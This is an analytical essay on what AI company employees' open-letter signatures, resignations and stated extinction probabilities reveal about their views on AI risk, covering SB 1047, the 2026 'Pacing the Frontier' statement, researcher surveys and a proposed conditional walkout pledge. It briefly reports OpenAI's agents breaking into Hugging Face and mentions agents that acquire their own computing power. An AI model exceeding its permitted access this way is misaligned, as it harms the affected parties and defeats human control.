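In 2024, a year before SB 53 became law, California's legislature passed a more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic cautiously favoured it and Elon Musk backed it. Current and former staff of these companies signed a letter supporting the bill that September, some against their employer's position and some in line with it. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

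### What an employer's position does to a signature

A company's position on a letter affects how many employees sign it and which ones. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees whose views stay the same whatever management does. If it endorses a letter about AI's dangers, 40 per cent of the strongly worried staff sign, along with 15 per cent of the mildly worried and 3 per cent of the unworried, who may want to be seen supporting their employer. If it opposes the letter, those rates fall to 10, 1 and 0 per cent.

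| Employees | Number | Signatures if the company endorses the letter | Signatures if the company opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worried | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Mildly worried | 300 | 45 | 3 |
| Not worried | 600 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 103 | 13 |

Employer opposition cuts the number of signatures by seven-eighths but raises the share of signers who are strongly worried from 39 to 77 per cent. Each signature is therefore better evidence of its signer's views, while the total is even weaker evidence of views across the workforce. An outsider who saw only the 13 names could be fairly confident that most of those people were very worried, but would not know that 387 worried colleagues had kept quiet.

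Some signers may also defy their employer for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disliking their managers or already planning to join a competitor that supports the letter. A signature shows disagreement only where the company and the letter differ, and in 2024 those differences were narrower than the headlines suggested.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models. Until 2027 a model would be covered if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, at a cost above $100 million, or spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model with a smaller but still large amount of computing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed these main duties on developers:

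- Before training began, they had to be able to shut the model down completely, and to protect it against theft and misuse.
- They had to write a safety and security protocol, with tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and publish a redacted copy.
- They could not release a model that posed such a risk.
- From 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

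The bill also protected employees who told the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner that a developer was breaking these rules or that a model was too dangerous.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill therefore addressed loss of control as well as misuse. It counted as a safety incident a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If the bill had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under that clause.

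### Where the companies stood

OpenAI and Anthropic set out their positions in letters dated 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the company opposed it. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage risks such as biological weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Kwon did not dispute that the risks existed, and he wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely.

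Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That slightly exaggerates, since Kwon did object to enforcement by state bodies. But the dispute was mainly about who should regulate AI, and hardly about how dangerous it was.

Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. The company had asked for changes a few weeks earlier (Anthropic, 2024) and got about half of them. Amodei expected that people might be able to misuse AI for serious harm within as little as one to three years. He thought the bill's main merit was that it would make every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. He still worried that auditors might enforce vague standards, that the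 attorney general could act before any harm had occurred, and that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter raising "significant concerns" from Rob Sherman, one of its senior privacy executives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Musk, whose company xAI the bill would probably have covered, endorsed it in late August (Fortune, 2024).

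### The September letter

The staff letter appeared on Monday 9 September, when the bill had passed both houses and was awaiting Newsom's decision. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers, all current or former employees of major AI companies. Axios put the number at around 120, and by the end of the month the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120.

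The signers believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". They thought it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. They called the bill a meaningful step forward.

OpenAI's management could have accepted nearly all of this. The company had already promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous abilities, and Kwon mentioned that commitment with pride in his letter. Only the support for SB 1047 contradicted the company's position. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore disagreeing with management about a law, and may not have thought AI was any more dangerous than Kwon did. Signers' willingness to disagree publicly over a bill their employer was trying to stop is better evidence of how strongly they felt than the text they signed.

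Tech.co, citing The San Francisco Standard, gives the number of signers who worked for companies that opposed the bill.

| Signers | Number | Their employer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 19 | Opposed |
| Current OpenAI staff | 15 | Opposed |
| Current Meta staff | 3 | Opposed |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic staff, former employees and anonymous signers | 76 | Mixed, or no employer to defy |

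A third of the signers, 37 people, openly disagreed with their employers. Some of the anonymous signers may have disagreed too, so 37 is a minimum. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and was growing quickly, so its 15 signers were less than 2 per cent of the staff.

The other signers took varying risks. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was close to his company's position, though the letter supported the bill with none of Amodei's reservations. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, signed about two weeks after Musk had backed the bill. By contrast, nobody at xAI appeared on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but he did not back Amodei's call for slower development until September 2026. We would expect this contrast if xAI's staff wait for Musk's approval, though one person's signature cannot prove that they do. Geoffrey Hinton,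 a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google, so he did not risk offending an employer.

The bill would also have protected signers who reported dangers at work. This was a small benefit to anyone who did not expect to become a whistleblower, but it gave those who did a good reason to sign that had little to do with biological weapons.

In 2024, when both employers opposed SB 1047, Google DeepMind supplied more signers than OpenAI. On the later *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI had far more signers than all of Google. OpenAI's endorsement probably increased its number of signers, but its workforce had also grown about thirteenfold since late 2023, which could explain the reversal without any change in opinion at either company.

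### Former staff and the missing counter-letter

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders the day after Kwon did. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) explains their reasons in far more detail than a signature can. They had joined the company to make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly.

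Their evidence was mostly about OpenAI's conduct. They wrote that it had released GPT-4 early in India, in breach of its own safety procedures, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also cited the agreements that threatened departing employees' shares. They thought the only reason none of these incidents had been catastrophic was that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of the bill's requirements, so the bill would mainly let the public hold the company to its promises.

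This letter shows that some signatures also reflected distrust of a particular company, which can make the same technology seem more dangerous. Someone who thinks powerful AI is safe if handled carefully, and that OpenAI is not careful, has good reason to support an outside audit. An OpenAI employee who was just as worried about the technology but trusted the management might have seen no need for the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed the September letter, which doesn't distinguish their reasons from those of the other signatories.

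No group of AI company employees appears to have published a letter against SB 1047. A public *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto the bill collected names through an online form, but it was not a staff letter. The lack of a staff letter is weak evidence that few employees opposed the bill, because those at OpenAI, Google and Meta who disliked it already had lobbyists and executives making their case and had little to gain by signing one. A letter against the bill from Anthropic employees would have been more revealing, because they would have been contradicting their chief executive.

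Experts outside the companies disagreed about SB 1047. The Markup (2024) reported that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and Google Cloud's former chief AI scientist, opposed it. People working at AI developers were probably no more united.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also complained that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

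The signers and the governor therefore agreed that the danger was real enough to need a law, but disagreed about SB 1047. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, from the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), quotes Wiener's complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

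### Signing after the boss

*Pacing the Frontier* put most of its signers in a much easier position, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by the day after publication. Amodei's name was seventh on the list, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 and later endorse the 2026 statement without changing its mind. In 2024 it wanted the federal government to lead, and the statement was addressed to the federal government. SB 1047 would also have subjected the company to audits, required it to publish protocols and exposed it to possible lawsuits, while the statement imposed no obligations. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, was less urgent than the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if acceleration became extreme enough, while the signers reported that the companies thought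 they could be close to automating AI research.

Because OpenAI had helped to shape the text, its staff could sign knowing that it stayed within limits the company accepted. Employees who wanted to say something stronger had to do so elsewhere, and several did. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that he would press a magic button to slow AI capabilities worldwide that same day, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). His post goes well beyond OpenAI's position, so it is much stronger evidence of his own views than his signature is. By contrast, his colleague Jason Wolfe began his comment on the statement's website by citing OpenAI's view that people should stay in control of AI and strongly agreeing with it. Wolfe may be as worried as roon, but his opinion is harder to separate from the company's.

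Comments that criticise the signer's own company are the most telling. Two Google employees made such comments under their own names, with nothing to gain at work by doing so. Swante Scholz wrote on *Pacing the Frontier*, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and thought those dynamics made catastrophe much more likely. Jon Wolverton thought competition was forcing all the labs to keep their work on catastrophic risks to a minimum.

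For the same reason, a Google signature is stronger evidence than one from Anthropic. Google had not officially endorsed the statement, and Meta's chief executive had complained about rivals' talk of doom on the day the statement appeared. These were milder signals than the outright opposition of 2024, so the signers took a smaller risk than the 37 had.

Anthropic's numbers are still useful despite the endorsements. If staff had felt bound to follow Amodei, far more than one in ten would have signed, as happened with the petition to reinstate Altman. Those who signed probably did support the bill, though perhaps only mildly.

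We could learn more from the order in which people signed. An employee who signed while the statement was circulating privately could not have been responding to a public endorsement, although they may have known that senior colleagues were involved. The organisers must have a record of when each signature arrived. If they published it without names, an analyst could see whether signatures from OpenAI employees jumped after the company's announcement.

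### Whether the letters serve the companies

Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suspected that the leading developers gave their endorsements because they wanted rules that would hold back the companies behind them, which economists call regulatory capture. The AI Daily Brief reports that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading labs to seek global constraints on the whole sector.

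Fixed compliance costs favor larger developers. If safety paperwork and audits cost every developer $5 million a year, that would equal 5 per cent of a $100 million training budget but 0.1 per cent of a $5 billion one. Limits on the pace of development could protect the leaders even more, because if every company had to improve at the same rate, a newcomer could catch up only by breaking the rule.

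Companies had other reasons to want a government scheme in July 2026. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A developer in that position might welcome an agreed international system only because it would be more predictable. Nolan also reports that the labs wanted rules that would make a slowdown verifiable and bind every company at once. Such rules are in the labs' interest, but a sincerely worried company would ask for them too.

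A related suspicion is that warnings work as advertising, but it is far from obvious that the statement would raise a company's share price. It says that AI may soon do its own research, which a company about to sell shares to the public would like investors to believe. But the same sentence invites governments to restrict the product. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on the story of AI's growth. A shareholder who took the statement seriously would have to weigh a more powerful technology against a government that might slow it down.

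These suspicions are much more plausible for executives than for ordinary employees. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares, and a favourable rule would raise their value by 10 per cent, or $200,000. If one more name among 1,300 raises the chance of getting that rule by one in a million, signing is worth 20 cents to the engineer, which is too little to motivate a public statement. An unworried engineer might still sign out of loyalty to the company. A chief executive owns far more shares, and a chief executive's endorsement might influence a government.

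SB 1047 also counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which large AI companies back regulation to hold back start-ups. The bill exempted developers who spent less than $100 million on training, and Amodei acknowledged that it would apply to large companies such as his own while leaving most smaller ones alone. Three of the biggest developers opposed it anyway. Investors in start-ups opposed it too, and Fortune described the fight as one between AI safety experts and some of the industry's top venture capitalists. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, said the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public and confrontational campaign against it.

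That reply works less well for 2026, because the leading companies were in favour and nobody yet knows what the pacing tools would require or whom they would bind. Some signers took the danger seriously. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in the hands of a few, but signed in the hope that early work would produce a better design.

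Other critics told the signers to stop their work themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked them for begging the government to halt it, and The AI Daily Brief noted that some of the accusations of virtue signalling came from inside Google DeepMind. The signers answered that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one. That is a reasonable argument against stopping altogether, but it does not excuse doing nothing. The Brief observed that co-founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition. John Schulman of Thinking Machines partly agreed and wrote that he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so a company can stop for a while when the reason is pressing enough.

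People can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules about it, so no single fact will settle the argument. But fear and profit predict different behaviour.

| What to look for | If the main motive is fear of AI | If the main motive is commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff support for a law that would cost their own employer money | Many still sign | Few sign |
| Former employees who have sold their shares | They go on signing | They lose interest |
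| Companies' lobbying over a detailed pacing law | They accept limits on their own models | They seek limits that fall mainly on newcomers |
| Companies' behaviour after selling shares to the public | They keep asking for the tools | They stop mentioning them |

SB 1047 came close to being the first of these tests. At least 37 employees passed by supporting the bill, and OpenAI's management failed by opposing it. Management can fairly say that it objected to a state law and would have judged a federal one differently. Its response to a federal bill with audits and penalties would show whether that is true.

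### The open-weights letter

A few days before *Pacing the Frontier*, companies signed a different letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It defends open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Willison reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

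The signatories argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because they can fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders cannot see. They also argued that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They wanted to discourage the US government from restricting open models, and they defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

Anthropic answered three days later in a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals or hostile governments. But he thought open models posed greater cyberattack and bioweapon risks, because their developers cannot easily monitor them or keep safeguards in place. He asked for stricter export controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety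 tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Within a week, OpenAI had supported both open weights and tools to slow AI down, while Anthropic had supported only the tools. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since the first concerned restrictions being discussed at the time and the second a possible future need. But they would be hard to combine in an emergency, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

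The two companies' public positions do differ, but they are the positions of management. A corporate signature counts once whether the company has 50 employees or 50,000, and business interests explain much of the list of signatories. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that a cheap open rival could undercut. The letter had no place for employees to sign, so it doesn't show how many people at OpenAI were uneasy about publishing weights, or how many at Anthropic would have liked to publish them.

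## How the letters compare with surveys, resignations and stated probabilities

Signatures are one of several sources on what people who build AI believe. Surveys have asked thousands of AI scientists about catastrophe, and in September 2026 several people at AI developers published their own estimates of the chance of extinction. None of the surveys below gives results for individual companies, so they can't be used to check signing rates. They show how much the answer depends on who is asked and how.

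### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group interested in AI's long-term effects, questioned researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a larger survey from University College London (UCL), which they reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the causes of that disagreement.

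| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | About 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 7.6% started it; 4.3% are in the final data | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
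| Field, 2025 | 111 | 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

The AI Impacts mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included the criticism that the framing encouraged alarm, and reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are.

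The survey in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* avoided asking for probabilities. The team identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers on a preprint server, where work is posted before journal review, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. About a tenth of those who answered the open question were most worried about malicious use, and another tenth about misuse through error or carelessness. Misinformation was the next most common worry. The team sorted the answers by hand and acknowledged that this was subjective. One respondent dismissed the rogue machines of science fiction and feared what people would do with "way more 'stupid' AI".

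Most of these people don't work at AI developers. In the UCL sample, 77 per cent were at universities or research organisations, which leaves fewer than a thousand people in industry and government combined, spread over dozens of countries. The team compared answers by sector but not by company. Tech Brew (2025) reported one difference between sectors, on copyright. A quarter of industry respondents thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available, while academics' views were closer to those of the British public, which were more restrictive.

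Field compared sectors by asking respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." The averages were 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. People in industry look slightly less worried than academics, but chance could easily produce that gap because the published averages and percentages are consistent with an industry group of only about 14 people. The same figures fit a group of only seven or eight safety researchers. The gap between them and everyone else is still too large for chance to easily explain, though most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

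More than three-quarters of the same respondents wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent thought people overstated those risks. Someone can believe both that a danger deserves attention and that the loudest warnings exaggerate it. Whether such a person would sign an open letter depends on which of these beliefs its drafters included.

### Reconciling the figures

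Journalists could quote the UCL figure of 3 per cent as proof that researchers aren't worried about extinction, and the AI Impacts figures as proof that they are. Both results could come from one group of people. Take 100 imaginary researchers:

| Researchers | Probability each gives to extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|
| 7 | 75% |
| 33 | 30% |
| 12 | 5% |
| 48 | 1% |

Their median answer is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent, the same as in 2023. Forty of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more, within the range AI Impacts found. If only the first seven named this danger as their greatest worry, the result would also match the UCL survey, in which 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

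That explanation assumes a lot about the 33 people in the second row, who would have to think there was a 30 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about, say, fake videos. Some researchers probably do, because they worry most about harms they can already see. The samples also differed. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in the field's most selective venues. The UCL list covered anyone with a recent AI paper on the server, including scientists who only apply AI in their own subject and social scientists who study it. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody can tell how much each contributes without asking the same people both questions.

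The similarity between the 3 per cent in the UCL survey and the 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day is a coincidence, and does not show that the two measures agree. All 100 researchers in the table could accept the statement's claim that there is "a real risk" of AI running beyond human control, including the 48 who think the risk is remote.

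The surveys do agree that hope and fear go together. Only 9 per cent of the UCL respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In 2023, 68 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists, a third of the whole sample, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Some of the people who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* held the same mixture of views.

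Researchers' opinion seems to have shifted towards slowing AI development, though the size of the change is hard to judge. In 2023, about 35 per cent of researchers wanted AI to develop more slowly, about 35 per cent wanted it faster, and 27 per cent were content with the pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. In the UCL survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

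These are three different questions. The first compared possible speeds with the current one, the second was only about the maximum speed, and the third was about the most advanced systems and added the option of stopping. A researcher who wanted more AI in medicine and a halt to superintelligence might have answered "faster" in 2023 and "stop" in 2026 without changing their mind. Three years of rapid progress and a summer of security incidents probably did change many minds, but the rise from 35 per cent to over 50 per cent doesn't show how many. The November majority is also weak evidence about the views of AI developers' own staff unless many of them were among the respondents.

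Who chooses to answer can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI risk, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but people who attend a discussion of AI risk would not be expected to resemble researchers in general. Signers of an open letter select themselves in much the same way.

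### After Jacob Coxon resigned

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning. He thought the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Colleagues and rivals then publicly expressed, under their own names, views that few had put in a letter. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a Time cover story, covered the resignation and the industry's growing alarm.

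Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thinks the chance of AI killing everyone is ">10% within the next decade." CBS News reported the figure in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Others then made similar-sounding statements that cover different things.

| Person | Connection to AI developers | Statement |
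|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% that AI leads to human extinction |
| Paul Christiano | Formerly OpenAI | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI | Loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |

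Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", meaning that no one should tolerate it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's remark. Ball made his remark in a personal essay about AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes. Irving set out his view in an October essay for Time, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

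These statements are far more specific than signatures. Nanda's earlier signatures on *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier* did not reveal his figure. Coxon also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The July count includes each of the three as one signature, although Kaplan and Pachocki kept running the research that Coxon left.

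Coxon, Kaplan and Pachocki may not disagree much about the danger. Whether people resign depends on fear, but also on whether they think they can do more good inside the company or outside it, and on whether they can afford to leave. Hubinger gave an estimate of the risk high enough to justify almost any career change but stayed, presumably because he thinks alignment research at Anthropic lowers that risk. Alex Turner had already left Google DeepMind over military contracts when he backed Coxon, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Anyone who used departures to measure risk beliefs would count Turner among the worried and miss Hubinger.

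The published estimates are a weak sample because people chose whether to share them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand had little reason to say so that week, and would have looked callous. If only 1 per cent of the roughly 26,000 people whom LinkedIn lists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the chance at 10 per cent or more, that would still be 260 people, many more than the handful whose posts made headlines that week. The same posts would also be consistent with a workforce in which 60 per cent thought so.

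The authors also did not choose their numbers independently. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" and Nanda's "at least 10 per cent" are both minimums at the same round figure, and it is easy to adopt a number that a respected colleague has already published. At calmer times, social pressure may instead lower people's estimates. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to explain why his survey of people who work on AI risk gave higher figures than earlier surveys. He suggested that people give lower estimates when their names will appear beside them, but also that his employer's pessimism might have influenced the answers.

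In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) made the more basic objection that no data lies behind the 10 per cent, and that its precision makes a guess look authoritative. This is largely fair as a criticism of the forecast. Hubinger judged the risk from present models to be low, so his estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet. But a guess still expresses a belief, and it is a much better record of what staff think than a signature. Even so, readers can disagree about what a stated probability means. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036, but Shendruk took it to end in 2030.

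### A random sample of staff

An independent survey could measure the whole spread of employees' beliefs about risk and separate those beliefs from policy preferences, which neither letters nor posts can do. The organisers would need a list of a company's employees, either from the company or compiled from LinkedIn, and would invite people from it at random. They could ask each person to estimate the probability of catastrophe over a stated period, and then ask separately what the company or government should do about it.

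Getting people to reply would be the hardest part of a survey. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees, 600 answer, and 120 of those (20 per cent) put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Sampling error is about three percentage points either way. But if none of the 400 who did not reply share that view, the true figure among those invited is 12 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 52 per cent. The organisers could narrow this range by picking 50 of the 400 at random and following up until they answer. If five of the 50 held the view, the best estimate would be 16 per cent.

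By the same arithmetic, the UCL survey is very weak evidence about the people who didn't reply. About 110 of the 99,516 people emailed named existential risk. The share of everyone emailed who would name it could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would, to 96 per cent, if all of them would. Nobody believes either extreme, but we can't rule out 1 per cent or 8 per cent without knowing why so few people replied.

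A staff survey could also make a signature count useful as evidence. Suppose it found that 80 per cent of OpenAI's staff had heard of *Pacing the Frontier* in time to sign, and that 60 per cent of those agreed with it. Then 48 per cent of staff would have both agreed with it and been able to sign. Only 3.3 per cent signed on the first day, so about 7 per cent of the supporters who could have signed would have been willing to. A second survey after the dismissals of October 2026 could show whether willingness or agreement had changed.

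The organisation that runs such a survey should not campaign on AI, for the reason Bensinger gave. Companies would have to let it survey their employees, and they have an incentive to refuse because a bad result would be quoted in hearings on AI regulation.

### Questions that hide the answer

Nervous employees may not believe promises of anonymity. Political scientists who study bribery or prejudice have the same problem. One of their solutions is the list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements they agree with but not which ones.

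Half the sample, chosen at random, sees four harmless statements:

- I joined this company less than a year ago.
- I worked on at least one weekend last month.
- I would rather live in a different city.
- I have never used a rival company's model.

The other half sees the same four and a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.3, the difference of 0.4 must come from the fifth statement, so about 40 per cent of staff agree with it. An individual answer reveals a belief only if someone agrees with all five. The organisers can avoid that by choosing four harmless statements that hardly anybody would accept together.

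Protecting respondents in this way makes the estimate less precise, because most of the variation in the answers comes from the items about weekends and house moves. The table compares the list experiment with two alternatives, each with 1,000 respondents at a company where 40 per cent hold the view. It assumes that a quarter of those who hold the view would hide it if asked directly.

| Method | What the respondent does | Expected result | Margin of error |
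|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Answers yes or no | 30% | ±3 points |
| Randomised response | Flips a coin in private, says yes on heads, tells the truth on tails | 40% | ±6 points |
| List experiment | Reports a number of statements | 40% | ±13 points |

The direct question gives a precise but wrong answer. With the coin, about 70 per cent of people say yes. Of these, 50 points come from people who got heads and had to say yes, and 20 come from honest believers who got tails. Because only half the sample got tails, the organisers double the 20 to reach 40. The coin method needs fewer respondents than the list for the same precision, but nervous employees must answer yes to a question about extinction whenever the coin comes up heads, and some will refuse. The list is easier to trust but much noisier. It would need about 19 times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct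 question answered honestly.

So a list experiment could give a rough figure for a whole company and show whether direct surveys miss a lot of hidden worry, but it could not compare safety researchers with salespeople. Between two companies with 1,000 respondents each, it would miss any difference smaller than about 19 points. Both indirect methods also rest on assumptions that the organisers can't fully check. If people who see the fifth statement become suspicious and report a lower number, the estimate will be too low, as it would be with a direct question.

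### A conditional pledge to walk out

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, is concerned with what researchers would do, not only what they believe. It would begin by surveying staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The survey would ask whether they might sign a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months, provided that at least N employees at each company also signed. Stopping could mean taking unpaid leave or a holiday, or coming to work but working only on safety. The survey would help to set N and K, and would ask people who refused what was holding them back.

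If enough researchers were interested, the second stage would be a secure website. Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would publish the names only if the condition was met. Until then, the public would see a total for each unnamed company, such as "Org. A: 27". The idea came partly from synthetic biologists, who agreed to halt research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

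Unlike an open letter, a secret conditional pledge doesn't need anyone to go first. For example, 60 researchers at one company might each be willing to walk out if at least 49 others did. In public, none of them would act because nobody is willing to start. If they could pledge in secret, with the threshold set at 50 pledges, all 60 would sign without waiting for each other, and the condition would be met at their company.

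The pledge is also meant to be more convincing than a statement of concern because walking out costs money, but this is only partly true before the condition is met. A researcher who would lose $100,000 in a walkout, and who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of one, gives up an expected $1,000 by pledging. The expected cost would be low for early signers and very high for the last few before the threshold. A total that kept climbing towards N would be strong evidence of worry, unlike one stuck at a few dozen.

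Because every company must take part, the least willing workforce can block the promise. Nobody from xAI was among the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, and a far riskier promise is unlikely to attract more signatures there. The author wondered whether Western researchers would sign without the Chinese companies. One reader replied that even xAI and Meta could not be left out of a year-long pause, because they were a few months behind the leaders.

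The author could not find a way to check that people work where they claim without exposing them to their employer. Verification usually involves sending a message to a work email address, which the company controls. This is less of a problem for the survey than for the pledge. If the organisers email a random sample of staff, the company learns nothing about an employee from the fact that they received the message, whereas an employee who asks a pledge website for a confirmation code has already shown interest.

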